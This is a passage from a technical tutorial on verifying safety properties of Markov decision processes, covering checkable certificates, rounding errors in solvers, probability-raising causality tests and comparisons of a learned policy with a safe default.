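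Farkas' lemma extends this to any system of linear inequalities. If the system has no solution, some combination of its rows gives a contradiction. For example, a search of the restricted example for a scheduler with harm of at least 1/2 fails, because combining the equations with the multipliers 7/16 and 1/2 gives "harm is at most 7/16". Funke, Jantsch and Baier introduced such multipliers to model checking in 2020 as Farkas certificates. A certificate lets a third party confirm a result without trusting the software that found it.

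### Certificates for models with loops

Farkas certificates, like the theorem about frequencies, require a model without end components. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation with certificates that work for every finite MDP. For an upper bound on harm, the test is still that no action may lead to a higher average ceiling. This test remains sound when the model has end components, because a run that stays in one forever never reaches the harm.

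A loop can make a false lower bound appear to hold, so Chatterjee and colleagues add a rank to each state, which limits its distance from the harm. Suppose we want to prove that harm has probability at least 1/4 in the original running example, whatever the scheduler does. We give the start a floor of 1/4 and c a floor of 1/2, and check that no action leads to a lower average floor. We then give harm rank 0, c rank 1 and the start rank 2, and check that every action can lead, with some positive probability, to a state of lower rank. Both A and B pass, so the bound holds. To prove a lower bound on the worst case instead, we need only one scheduler that achieves it, which the certificate can include.

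Chatterjee and colleagues list several reasons not to trust a model checker's result without checking it: ordinary bugs, subtly unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in outside components such as commercial linear-programming solvers. While they were adding certificates to the model checker Storm, the checks exposed bugs in their own new code. They also wrote a separate checker and proved its method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The checker usually handles models with up to about a million states within 30 seconds.

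The guarantee starts from the explicit table of states and probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the software that produces this table from a more readable description of the system, or the code that reads the files.

### What rounding does to a proof

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and a small rounding error can invalidate a certificate. In the restricted example, the ceiling for the start is 0.4375, and A′ reaches it exactly, so the check fails if a tool rounds the ceiling down to 0.437. Rounding every ceiling up doesn't reliably fix this. If the ceiling for c is rounded up to 0.51 and the start's stays at 0.4375, A′ leads to an average of 0.44125. That is above the start's ceiling, so the certificate is invalid even though both numbers are true upper bounds.

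Such failures are common in practice. Chatterjee and colleagues tested a standard method that closes in on the answer from above and below, and with ordinary rounding it produced many invalid certificates. They reduced the number by rounding in the safe direction at every step, up for upper bounds and down for lower ones, and by moving only part of the way to each new estimate, which leaves some slack in the inequalities. They check every certificate with exact fractions, whatever method produced it, so a rounding error may leave them without a proof but can't make them accept a false one.

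Without an exact check, the errors can be large. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small family of models. A run starts between two chains of n states. One action moves it a single step along a chain with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends it back to the start, while another jumps straight to one of the two ends with equal probability. The highest probability of finishing at the favourable end is 2/3, however long the chains are. With default settings, the commercial solver Gurobi gets this right up to n = 18. For longer chains it returns a value close to 1/2, as does every other solver tested that uses rounded arithmetic, though some fail only on longer chains.

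The error occurs because a solver accepts a solution that violates the inequalities by less than a small tolerance, which is one millionth by default in Gurobi. Near the start of a long chain, the advantage of moving over jumping is smaller than this tolerance. Tightening the tolerance to one billionth delays the error until n = 29, but Hartmanns and colleagues found a chain long enough to cause the error at every tolerance they tested.

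If the favourable end in this example were the harm, a tool could report that the probability of harm stays below 0.6 when the worst case is 0.67, in a model with about 40 states. An exact check would catch the error, because no valid set of ceilings can give the start state a value below 2/3. I think this is a strong reason to require a certificate whenever a safety decision depends on the result.

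### How fast is it?

Value iteration and policy iteration can also find the worst case. Value iteration starts with a guess at the probability of harm from every state, usually 0 everywhere except at the harm, and repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest average over next states that any action gives. Policy iteration starts with one scheduler, calculates its probability of harm from every state, switches to any action that would raise that probability, and repeats until nothing changes. In theory linear programming should be the fastest of the three, because its running time is guaranteed to grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, while the other two can take exponentially long.

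In practice, linear programming usually performs worse than the other methods. Hartmanns and colleagues compared the methods on 80 benchmark problems, allowing 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory for each. They chose problems that took at least one method more than 5 seconds and that at least one method could solve within two minutes.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
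| Value iteration, simple stopping rule | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, sound stopping rule | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming, Gurobi | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming, HiGHS (open source) | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Linear programming, SoPlex with exact fractions | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Policy iteration with exact fractions | 50 | 0 | 30 |

The simple stopping rule ends the calculation when the guesses have almost stopped changing, which can happen while they are still far from the answer. The sound rule also tracks an upper bound. The comparison slightly disadvantages linear programming, because the exact policy iteration in the table solves the model piece by piece and the linear programmes don't. Giving Gurobi 16 processor threads raised its score to about 55, still well behind value iteration. The order can change on individual problems, and Hartmanns and colleagues advise anyone with a slow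 model to try several methods.

Chatterjee and colleagues ran versions of value and policy iteration that also produce certificates, under the same 15-minute limit. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and models with more than 10 million states usually ran out of time. Between them, exact policy iteration and the best version of value iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. Exact policy iteration typically took at most twice as long when it also produced a certificate.

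For a plain threshold on harm, the sensible first choice is value iteration with a sound stopping rule, followed by an exact check of the certificate. The frequency equations are worth the added work when the property needs extra rows or compares probabilities in a way that a single maximum can't capture.

Linear programming may also have an advantage over value iteration when the probabilities are conditional. Hartmanns and colleagues ran a separate test on 200 problems from the monitoring of running systems, where the task is to calculate the risk of carrying on, given the observations so far. The standard method sends runs that don't fit the observations back to the start, which makes value iteration converge very slowly. Value iteration gave wrong answers on many of the problems, and both linear programming and policy iteration did clearly better.

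## Why does a probability-raising condition add a quadratic constraint?

The frequency equations are linear, and so is the probability of harm. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another. Comparing it with a third and clearing the fraction multiplies two unknowns, which makes the constraint quadratic. Baier and colleagues work through the algebra for the claim that a candidate set C always raises the probability of harm. A solution to their constraint system gives a counterexample, which is a scheduler that reaches C without making harm more likely. The safety claim, that C never raises the probability of harm, needs the same algebra with the inequality reversed.

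### From a fraction to a product

A run that ends in harm either visits C first or doesn't. For a given scheduler, let

- p be the probability of reaching C,
- v be the probability of reaching C and then ending in harm,
- u be the probability of ending in harm without visiting C.

The probability of harm given C is v/p, and the overall probability of harm is u + v. Under the global version of the property, which treats C as a unit, C raises the probability of harm if

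v/p > u + v

The scheduler reaches C, so p is positive and we can multiply both sides by it. Moving the terms with v to the left gives

(1 − p) · v > p · u

A scheduler's choices before the run reaches C determine p and u, and its choices afterwards affect only v. Since 1 − p is never negative, reducing v can only make the claim harder to satisfy. So if any scheduler refutes the claim, one that makes harm as unlikely as possible after the run reaches C also refutes it.

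Baier and colleagues can therefore replace all the actions at each state c in C with a single forced action that leads to harm with probability w_c and to safety otherwise. Here w_c is the lowest probability of harm that any scheduler can achieve from c, which is a standard quantity to compute. In the running example, there was no choice at c, so w_c = 1/2 and the model doesn't change. In the earlier example with memory, the run goes from c back to s, where "exit" leads to harm with probability 1/4 and "loop" gives a higher probability, so w_c = 1/4.

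After this change, a run stops as soon as it leaves a candidate state. It can't visit two candidate states or the same one twice, so the expected number of visits to c is the probability of reaching c. To prepare for the equations, the model also gets separate terminal states for harm after C and harm without C, and the quotient replaces any end components.

### The five constraints

The unknowns are the expected frequencies x(s, a). The system also uses these abbreviations, where L is the probability that the scheduler picks A in the running example:

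| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| x_c | Probability of reaching the candidate state c | (1 − L)/2 |
| x_C | Probability of reaching C, the sum of x_c over its members | (1 − L)/2 |
| w_c | Lowest probability of harm from c, a known number | 1/2 |
| x_unc | Probability of harm without a visit to C ("uncovered" harm) | L |

The constraints are:

- S1: x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.
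- S2: the frequency equation for the start state.
- S3: the frequency equations for all other states.
- S4: 0 ≥ (1 − x_C) · Σ x_c · w_c − x_C · x_unc, where the sum runs over the members c of C.
- S5: x_C > 0.

S1 to S3 ensure that the numbers correspond to a real scheduler. S4 negates the inequality derived above, with x_C replacing p, the sum replacing v and x_unc replacing u. S5 requires the scheduler to reach C. Baier and colleagues prove that the system has a solution exactly when C fails to satisfy the global condition.

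The right-hand side of S4 also has a familiar meaning. Multiplied out, it is

Pr(C and harm) − Pr(C) · Pr(harm)

which statisticians call the covariance of the two events. It is positive if harm is more common after C than overall, and negative if harm is less common after C.

In the running example the covariance is

(1 − x_c) · ½x_c − x_c · L = x_c · (1 − 3L)/4

The second factor, (1 − 3L)/4, is the probability of harm after c (1/2) minus the overall probability of harm (1/4 + 3L/4). So c raises the probability of harm exactly when L is below 1/3.

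| L | Harm after c | Harm overall | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | −1/32 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/24 |
| 1 | undefined | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why S5 is needed. "Always A" satisfies S4 because its covariance is 0, but it never reaches c, so it does not refute the claim. S5 excludes it, leaving the schedulers with 1/3 ≤ L < 1. At L = 1/3 the two probabilities are equal, which refutes the claim that c makes harm strictly more likely.

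### With one candidate state, the product cancels

If C has a single member c, the covariance always splits into two factors, as it did in the running example:

x_c · (w_c − Pr(harm))

S5 requires x_c to be positive, so we can divide S4 by it to get Pr(harm) ≥ w_c, which is linear. The only remaining difficulty is the strict inequality in S5, which an ordinary linear programme can't express.

Baier and colleagues' Algorithm 4.5 avoids this without solving a constraint system. It computes w_c, gives c its forced action, and then computes q, the highest probability of harm from the start in the changed model. There are three cases.

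1. If q < w_c, then c always raises the probability of harm, because no scheduler can bring the overall probability up to w_c.
2. If q > w_c, the claim is false. The scheduler that achieves q may never reach c, but we can follow it on most runs and use the remaining runs to visit c. If its share of the runs is between w_c/q and 1, harm stays above w_c overall and the mixture still reaches c.
3. If q = w_c, the answer depends on whether a scheduler can reach c without giving up any harm. The algorithm keeps only the actions that achieve the maximum in each state. If the start can still lead to c, the claim is false, and otherwise it is true.

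In the running example, q = 1 and w_c = 1/2, so the claim is false. In the restricted version, where A′ replaces A, the highest probability of harm is 7/16, which is below 1/2, so c always raises the probability. The certificate for the 7/16 bound also proves this claim when combined with a proof that harm has probability at least 1/2 from c.

A tie occurs if we replace A with an action that leads to harm half the time and to safety otherwise, so that q = w_c = 1/2. Only the new action achieves the maximum, and it never leads to c. Any scheduler that reaches c must sometimes pick B, which brings the overall probability of harm below 1/2, so the claim is true. If we add a further action that leads straight to c, the claim becomes false. A scheduler that always takes this action visits c on every run and has an overall probability of harm of 1/2, so visiting c does not change the probability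 of harm.

Rounded arithmetic can't tell an exact tie from a near miss, so a tool that has to settle this third case needs exact fractions.

Computing the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a set takes polynomial time. The strict condition applies to each member of C separately, so Baier and colleagues run this computation once per member and conclude that the condition can also be decided in polynomial time. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) is about how likely a given set is to satisfy the strict condition when the model's transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters.

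For the strict condition, only the state under test should get the forced action. Suppose the start leads to c with probability 0.5, to d with probability 0.4 and to safety with probability 0.1. Harm follows c with probability 0.5, and the scheduler can set the probability of harm after d anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If it chooses 1, the overall probability of harm is 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65, which is above 0.5, so c doesn't raise it. Forcing the lowest value at d as well would give 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 and make c look like a cause under every scheduler. Baier and colleagues state the replacement for the whole set under both conditions, but this example contradicts it for the strict one. Their algorithm changes one state at a time, so it handles this example correctly.

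If a run can pass from one candidate state to another, runs that reach a different candidate before c should continue in an unchanged copy of the model, because the strict condition applies only to runs that reach c before the other candidates. This roughly doubles the size of the model, but the check still takes polynomial time.

### With several candidate states, it doesn't

The global condition has no such shortcut. When the members of C have different values of w_c, the sum in S4 is not a fixed multiple of x_C, and the covariance doesn't factor.

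For example, suppose that action D in the initial state leads to c1, where harm is certain. Action E leads to c2 with probability 1/2 and to safety otherwise, and harm never follows c2. Let C contain c1 and c2.

- Under "always D", every run visits C and ends in harm. The probability is 1 after C and 1 overall.
- Under "always E", harm never happens, so the probability is 0 after C and 0 overall.
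- Under an even mix, harm has probability 1/2 overall. The run reaches C with probability 3/4, so harm has probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 after C.

Both deterministic schedulers satisfy S4 and S5, but the mixture halfway between them doesn't. This can't happen in a linear programme, because any mixture of two solutions is also a solution.

If we fix x_C at a number such as 0.3, S4 becomes linear again, because x_C is then just a constant multiplying the other unknowns. Solving one linear programme for each of many values of x_C is a simple way to look for witnesses. But if the search finds none, a witness could still exist at a value it skipped.

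#### How hard is the global condition?

Baier and colleagues show that checking the global condition is in coNP. The condition fails if some scheduler reaches C without making harm more likely. Because the problem is in coNP, every such failure has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the certificate may still take exponential time with every known method.

A simplified version of the argument starts from the scheduler with the lowest covariance. Suppose we know which of its frequencies are zero. All the others could move slightly up or down, so the covariance must have zero slope in every direction that the frequency equations still allow. The slope of a quadratic expression is linear, so this requirement is a set of linear equations. The certificate is therefore just the list of zero frequencies, and the checker solves the equations and tests the result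 against S1 to S5. If the lowest covariance is exactly 0, the checker also has to look for a solution that reaches C, which takes one more linear programme.

In the running example, the covariance is (1 − L)(1 − 3L)/8. Its slope is zero when 6L − 4 = 0, so L = 2/3. The covariance there is −1/24, so the scheduler that picks A two-thirds of the time is a witness.

The coNP result improved on an earlier one in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2022), which checked the whole system with a general procedure for deciding whether polynomial inequalities have a solution in real numbers. That procedure needs only polynomial memory, but this is a weaker guarantee than coNP. Every problem in coNP can be solved with polynomial memory, but it is not known whether every problem solvable with polynomial memory is in coNP.

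It is an open question whether the global condition can be checked in polynomial time. Baier and colleagues note that solving quadratic inequalities under linear constraints is NP-hard in general, and that their system isn't in the convex class for which fast methods exist. A single product can be enough to make a problem hard. Matsui proved that linear multiplicative programming, which optimises a product of linear functions under linear constraints, is NP-hard, and *On the Complexity of Linear Programs with Parametric Constraint Matrices* (2026) builds on that proof.

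The quadratic constraint is only weak evidence that the global condition is hard to check. To show that the system isn't convex, Baier and colleagues use a case with one candidate state and a fixed x_unc, where S4 contains −x_c² times a positive number. But Algorithm 4.5 solves cases with one candidate state in polynomial time, and the other constraints may make the general case easy too.

If the model has no open choices, there is only one covariance to calculate, and this takes polynomial time for any C.

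### What a witness scheduler looks like

Dividing the frequencies as before turns a solution of S1 to S5 into a memoryless scheduler for the changed model. To use this scheduler in the original model, we have to undo the forced action at each candidate state. The scheduler follows the solution until the run first reaches C, then always picks an action that makes harm least likely. Its memory therefore needs only two modes, "before C" and "after C".

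Baier and colleagues prove that if C fails the global condition, some scheduler with two modes is a counterexample. The first mode may choose actions at random, and the second can be deterministic.

The two earlier examples showed that neither randomisation nor memory can be dropped in general. In the running example, the witness has to randomise but doesn't need memory, because no choices remain after c.

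The example with memory needs no randomisation. Its witness picks "loop" before visiting c and "exit" afterwards, which gives x_c = 1/4 and x_unc = 1/4, and since w_c = 1/4 the covariance is

3/4 · 1/4 · 1/4 − 1/4 · 1/4 = −1/64

Baier and colleagues show that end components do not require extra memory. In the quotient, a scheduler might stay in an end component forever with probability 0.4 and leave with probability 0.6. To imitate this exactly in the original model, it would have to toss a coin on entering and remember the result. But if we vary the probability of leaving and hold everything else fixed, the covariance traces a downward-opening parabola or a straight line, so its lowest value is at probability 0 or 1. If a mixed choice refutes the claim, then either always staying or always leaving refutes it too.

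A computer can construct the two-mode scheduler from a solution of S1 to S5 in polynomial time. An engineer can then apply the scheduler to the original model and calculate both probabilities directly, without having to trust the quadratic solver.

### Reversing the inequality for safety

Baier and colleagues consider only the claim that C always raises the probability of harm. We use the same steps to derive the test below for "never raises", which isn't in their paper.

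C never raises the probability of harm if, under every scheduler that reaches it,

(1 − p) · v ≤ p · u

A hostile scheduler now wants v to be as large as possible. Once the run reaches C, it should therefore make harm as likely as it can. Let m_c be the highest probability of harm from c, and give each candidate state a forced action that leads to harm with probability m_c. A witness for the violation is then a solution of S1 to S3 with

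(1 − x_C) · Σ x_c · m_c − x_C · x_unc > 0

S5 is no longer necessary, because the left-hand side is 0 for any scheduler that never reaches C.

For a set with several members, the reversed condition is also in coNP. A violation exists exactly when the highest covariance is above 0, and the argument about slopes applies to the highest point as well as the lowest. Given the list of zero frequencies, linear equations again yield a witness. *Mixed-integer Quadratic Programming is in NP* (Del Pia, Dey and Molinaro, 2014) supports this with a more general theorem: if the decision version of such a quadratic problem has a solution, it has one of polynomial size.

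In the example with D and E, neither deterministic scheduler makes harm more likely after C than overall, but under an even mix of the two, the probability of harm is 1/2 overall and 2/3 after C. A tool that checked only the deterministic schedulers would therefore wrongly declare the set safe.

#### The test for a single state

Now let the candidate set contain one reachable state w, with maximal harm m. Give w its forced action, and let h be the lowest probability of harm from the start in this changed model. Then

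w never raises the probability of harm exactly when h ≥ m

In the changed model, the probability of harm after visiting w is always m. If h ≥ m, the overall probability of harm is at least m under every scheduler, so no visit to w can raise it.

For the other direction, suppose h < m and take a scheduler that achieves h. If it reaches w, it is a witness, since harm has probability m after w and only h overall. If it doesn't, we mix in a scheduler that does, with a share small enough to keep the overall probability of harm below m. The mixture is then a witness. Ties need no separate case, because "never raises" allows the two probabilities to be equal.

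The test needs only a maximum from w and a minimum from the start, so it runs in polynomial time. A third party could confirm a pass using two certificates, one for an upper bound for w in the original model and one for a lower bound for the start in the changed model, provided the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound.

In the running example m = 1/2 and h = 1/4, so c fails, and "always B" is a witness.

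Computing h in the original model instead of the changed one can produce a false alarm. Suppose every run goes from the start to w, where the scheduler chooses between certain harm and certain safety. A state that every run visits can't raise the probability of anything, so w should pass. In the changed model h = m = 1, so w passes. In the original model the lowest probability of harm is 0, because the scheduler can choose safety at w, and comparing this with m = 1 would wrongly flag w.

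#### Almost everything fails

We can also write the test in terms of the runs that miss w. If a scheduler reaches w on some runs but not all, w doesn't raise the probability of harm exactly when

u / (1 − p) ≥ m

The left-hand side is the probability of harm among runs that never visit w. To pass, the highest probability of harm from w must therefore be no greater than the lowest probability of harm from the alternatives.

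This is why a safe alternative makes almost every other state fail the test. If a delivery robot's user can leave it in its dock all day, where it can't hurt anyone, then h = 0, and every street where an accident is possible fails, even if the probability is one in a million.

A model can also pass because it is more dangerous. Suppose B in the running example instead behaves like A one-third of the time. The lowest probability of harm rises from 1/4 to 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/2, which equals m. So c now passes, even though the only change is that harm is more likely in runs that avoid c.

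A tolerance makes the test less brittle. In the changed model, the probability of harm after w is m, so it exceeds the overall probability by at most m − h. Some scheduler reaches this bound or comes arbitrarily close to it. An engineer can therefore require, for example, m − h ≤ 0.01 and accept any state that raises the probability of harm by at most one percentage point. But for the robot, h is 0, so the requirement becomes m ≤ 0.01, which limits the probability of harm from each street without comparing it to the overall probability.

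## Can a policy be compared with a safe default in the same environment?

Designers often want to know whether the learned policy ever makes harm more likely than the default policy would, and may not care whether one state is worse than average. This comparison looks easier than the tests for candidate states because it involves no conditional probability. It subtracts one linear expression from another, so no product of unknowns appears. The difficulty is making sure that both policies face the same environment.

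### Two copies of the model

Make two copies of the model. In the first, the policy makes all of the agent's choices, and in the second, the default makes them. Only the environment's choices stay open. Let p be the start of the first copy and d the start of the second. The policy fails if some scheduler gives

Pr_p(harm) > Pr_d(harm)

where the subscript shows where the run starts.

For example, suppose a car's software must handle a road that is either dry (u) or icy (v), and the environment determines which.

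| Environment's choice | Harm under the policy | Harm under the default |
|---|---|---|
| u (dry) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| v (icy) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The probability of harm is 0.1 lower under the policy than under the default on either road. The difference is the same if the road is icy with probability q, since harm then has probability 0.1 + 0.2q under the policy and 0.2 + 0.2q under the default. A sensible test should therefore pass this policy.

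### The algorithm

Gerlach and colleagues published an algorithm for such comparisons in 2025 and extended it in 2026. It checks what they call "relational reachability" properties, which compare a weighted sum of reachability probabilities with a fixed number. The probabilities may have different start states, targets and schedulers. To compare a policy with the default, the probability of harm under the policy gets weight 1 and the probability of harm under the default gets weight −1. The algorithm then checks whether any scheduler makes the sum greater than 0. It has four steps.

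1. List every distinct pair of a start state and a scheduler in the property. Here the pairs are (p, σ) and (d, σ), where σ is the scheduler.
2. For each pair, add to the state a record of which targets the run has already visited. A run earns a target's weight as a reward on its first visit and nothing on later visits, so the expected total reward equals the weighted sum of probabilities.
3. Find the highest expected reward for each pair, by linear programming or value iteration.
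4. Add up these maxima and compare the total with the fixed number.

In the road example, harm is terminal, so no run can visit it twice and the record makes no difference. The highest expected reward from p is 0.3, on the icy road. From d, harm earns −1, so the highest expected reward is −0.2, on the dry road. Their total, 0.1, is greater than 0, so the algorithm reports a violation.

The record matters when a run can continue after reaching a target. In an example from Gerlach and colleagues, one target has weight 1 and another has weight −1/2. The best scheduler starts with an action that eventually leads to each target with probability 1/2. After reaching the good target, the run can return to the start, where repeating that action would risk the penalty and could add no further reward. The scheduler therefore switches to a different action, which it can do only if it has a record of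 which target was reached. Its expected reward is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (−1/2) = 1/4.

The algorithm also needs the lowest expected rewards to check whether two probabilities can be equal or within ε of each other. Mixing the schedulers that give the lowest and highest rewards can achieve any value in between. If value iteration gives only bounds on the rewards and the fixed number lies between those bounds, the algorithm returns "inconclusive".

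The record can double the number of states for each different target, so the running time is exponential in the number of targets but polynomial in the size of the model. The default comparison has only one target, the harm, so it takes polynomial time. As with the single-state test, two certificates are enough to confirm a pass.

If there are several kinds of harm, the claim that the policy makes none of them more likely can be tested separately for each one. Finding a single environment in which the policy makes two harms more likely is harder, because both inequalities must hold under the same scheduler. The 2026 paper handles such combinations with a larger linear programme, which the software doesn't yet include.

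### The scheduler knows which policy it faces

The violation in the road example comes from the first step, which treats (p, σ) and (d, σ) as separate problems although σ is the same scheduler in both. Lemma 1 of the 2025 paper justifies this step by showing that, for any two schedulers and any two different start states, a single scheduler can behave like the first scheduler from one start state and like the second from the other. This is possible because a scheduler with memory can use the whole history of the run, which includes the start state.

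Requiring the same scheduler on both sides therefore has no effect. The policy passes exactly when

max Pr_p(harm) ≤ min Pr_d(harm)

so the test compares the policy's worst case with the default's best case. In the road example, the scheduler makes the road icy for the policy and dry for the default, which gives 0.3 against 0.2. No real road is like that.

With two separate copies, the scheduler doesn't need memory, because the copies share no states. Memory matters when the two runs pass through the same state. Gerlach and colleagues give an example in which one start state leads to the other, which is the only state with a choice. Every memoryless deterministic scheduler gives both starts the same probability of reaching the target. A scheduler that remembers where the run began can make the probabilities differ by choosing differently for each start.

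The choice of which schedulers to allow can change the result, as it does in a set of seven benchmark mazes. The property tested is that, however a robot moves, it is at least as likely to reach a target from one location as from another, which has the same form as the comparison with a safe default. The property holds in four of the mazes if the robot must follow the same memoryless deterministic rule from both locations, but it fails in all seven if all schedulers are allowed.

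The test can err only by overstating the policy's greatest excess harm over the default. A policy that passes therefore does no more harm than the default in any environment the model covers, but a violation may be a false alarm. The error is at most the spread in the default's harm, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values over all schedulers. It is also at most the spread in the policy's harm. In the road example, the test gives an excess of 0.1 when the true figure is −0.1, so the error is 0.2, which is the whole spread. If the default is a robot that stays in its dock and never hurts anyone, its spread is 0 and the test is exact.

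### Making both policies face the same environment

What to do about false alarms depends on what the scheduler stands for. An attacker may well know which software a car is running and adapt to it, but would try to cause harm in either case. The natural comparison is then between the two worst cases:

max Pr_p(harm) ≤ max Pr_d(harm)

The policy in the road example passes, since 0.3 is less than 0.4. But this test can also pass a policy that is worse than the default in an ordinary environment. A policy with a harm probability of 0.4 on dry roads and 0.1 on icy ones would still pass, although it would be twice as likely as the default to cause harm on dry roads.

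The weather doesn't depend on the software, so both policies should face the same weather. One solution is to list the possible types of environment and compare the policies in each. If the policy is no worse than the safe default in every type, it is no worse when the type is random, because the overall difference in harm is an average of the differences for each type.

A linear programme can do this without a list if the environment makes its choice once, at the start. Let x_u be the expected frequency of u in the policy's copy and y_u its frequency in the default's copy. Adding the equation

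x_u = y_u

forces the two copies to have the same chance of a dry road. The highest possible value of Pr_p(harm) − Pr_d(harm) is then −0.1, and the policy passes. (This constraint and the one below follow from the frequency equations and are not part of Gerlach and colleagues' algorithm.)

Later choices are harder. Suppose a pedestrian may step into the road at a junction, and the policy reaches the junction more often than the default does. Equal frequencies would now be the wrong requirement. The pedestrian should step out on the same fraction of visits in both copies. For a state s and an action a of the environment, this means

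x(s, a) / x(s) = y(s, a) / y(s)

and clearing the fractions gives

x(s, a) · y(s) = y(s, a) · x(s)

This constraint contains a product of unknowns, so the default comparison becomes quadratic too, with one such constraint for every choice the two copies share.

#### How hard is it to share a strategy?

Gerlach and colleagues study a related problem, in which both probabilities are computed under the same memoryless deterministic scheduler. Checking whether such a scheduler can make two probabilities equal is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. If the scheduler may use memory and randomisation, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

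The proof uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once. In the proof's MDP, each move along the network succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the run. The scheduler can stop at any point and reach the target from there. The probability of reaching the target therefore halves with every move, so the length of the route can be worked out from it. The second probability is fixed at the value that a route visiting every point once would give. A memoryless deterministic scheduler can't pass through a point twice and still reach the target, because it would repeat the same loop until the run ended. It can therefore match the second probability only by following a Hamiltonian path.

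This doesn't settle the safety question, because that question is about an inequality. Finding a memoryless deterministic scheduler under which the policy is more harmful is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed scheduler in polynomial time. Gerlach and colleagues leave open whether the problem is also NP-hard. An exhaustive search has to list the deterministic strategies, and their number doubles with every two-way choice.

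Such a list can also miss violations. Suppose the environment chooses u or v on two occasions that it can't tell apart. The policy causes harm exactly when the two choices differ, while the default causes harm with probability 0.3 whatever the choices are. A deterministic environment makes the same choice both times, so the policy never causes harm. If the environment tosses a fair coin each time instead, the policy causes harm with probability 0.5, which is higher than the default's 0.3.

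Whether a memoryless strategy is realistic depends on the environment. Gerlach and colleagues make a similar distinction for models whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain ranges. Memoryless schedulers correspond to a static environment, where each probability has one unknown value, while schedulers with memory correspond to a dynamic one, where the value may change between visits to the same state. A memoryless scheduler might suit the grip of a particular road surface, but not a person who learns from earlier encounters with the car.

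#### Logics that compare whole runs

A more general approach is to write the comparison in a logic for hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several runs of a system. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) introduced one such logic for MDPs, called PHL, and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) independently introduced a version of HyperPCTL for MDPs. Both let the user quantify over schedulers and can require two sets of runs to match step by step. In principle, an engineer could use such a requirement to state that two environments behave alike.

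However, model checking is undecidable for both logics, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every model and formula. Relational reachability avoids this problem because it needs only probabilities that a computer can calculate separately in the original model once the schedulers are fixed. Properties that match runs step by step generally require a larger model in which several copies of the original run side by side.

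The two papers handle undecidability differently. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* allows schedulers with memory and gives one procedure for proving formulas and another for refuting them. Both procedures are sound but may fail to find an answer, and the prototype implements only the one for refutation. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* considers only memoryless deterministic schedulers, which makes the problem decidable, and solves it with a general-purpose constraint solver. This restriction rules out decoupling through memory, but two separate copies would still need a rule that ties their choices together.

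### Benchmarks

Gerlach and colleagues tested their software in 2026 on a laptop, using one processor core, 16 GB of memory and at most one hour per problem. They compared it with HyperProb, which uses a constraint solver, and HyperPAYNT, which rules out schedulers in groups. Both tools search only memoryless deterministic schedulers.

| Problem | States | Gerlach and colleagues | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
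|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, 20 tosses | 383 | under 1 s | over 1 hour | under 1 s |
| Biased coin, 200 tosses | 39,803 | 11 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |
| Biased coin, 400 tosses | 159,603 | 1,761 s | out of memory | over 1 hour |
| Robot and janitor, 200 × 200 grid | 7,979,603 | 53 s | not supported | over 1 hour |
| Encryption timing, small | 423 | under 1 s | 3,055 s | under 1 s |
| Encryption timing, large | 1,425,379 | 556 s | out of memory | over 1 hour |
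| Two threads with a secret | 60,012 | under 1 s | out of memory | 1,076 s |
| Password timing | 985,605 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

The robot problem is the closest to verifying an agent. The robot follows a fixed policy of moving right along the bottom of the grid and then up to its target in the top corner. The scheduler controls a janitor who can get in the way. The property is that any two strategies for the janitor give the robot the same chance of success, to within 0.00001. It holds if the janitor starts in the target corner, from where the janitor can't hinder the robot, and fails if the janitor starts one cell away and can always block the robot.

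The coin problem extends von Neumann's method to any even number of tosses, keeping the first result if heads and tails come up equally often. With two tosses and the same range of biases as before, the probabilities of returning heads and tails are not always equal, but they never differ by more than 0.1. The largest difference is about 0.042, which a scheduler achieves by using a bias towards heads of 0.61 on the first toss and 0.59 on the second, whatever the first result was.

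The method gets worse with more tosses. For 20 tosses, the difference can exceed 0.1. The results table is right about this, and the paper's text is wrong. Suppose the scheduler uses a bias of 0.61 on the first toss. If that toss is tails, it keeps using 0.61. If it is heads, the scheduler uses 0.59 until the last toss, when it picks whichever bias is more likely to even up the numbers of heads and tails. The probabilities of the two outcomes then differ by about 0.108.

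The number of states predicts running time poorly. The coin models contain many loops, which slow value iteration, so a coin model with 160,000 states takes far longer than a robot model with 8 million. In the encryption problem, building the model takes almost all of the time. Running time also depends on the software version. The 400-toss problem took only 218 seconds in the 2025 experiments, and Gerlach and colleagues attribute the slowdown to changes in Storm, which their software uses.

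The last four rows also show why decoupling matters outside AI safety. These problems concern whether an observer can learn a secret, such as an encryption key, from a program's running time or output. The scheduler decides which thread runs next, and the secret is part of the start state. A scheduler with memory can therefore base its decisions on the secret and leak it that way. A reported violation does not by itself show that an ordinary thread scheduler, which has no access to the key, would leak it.

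### Comparing single actions

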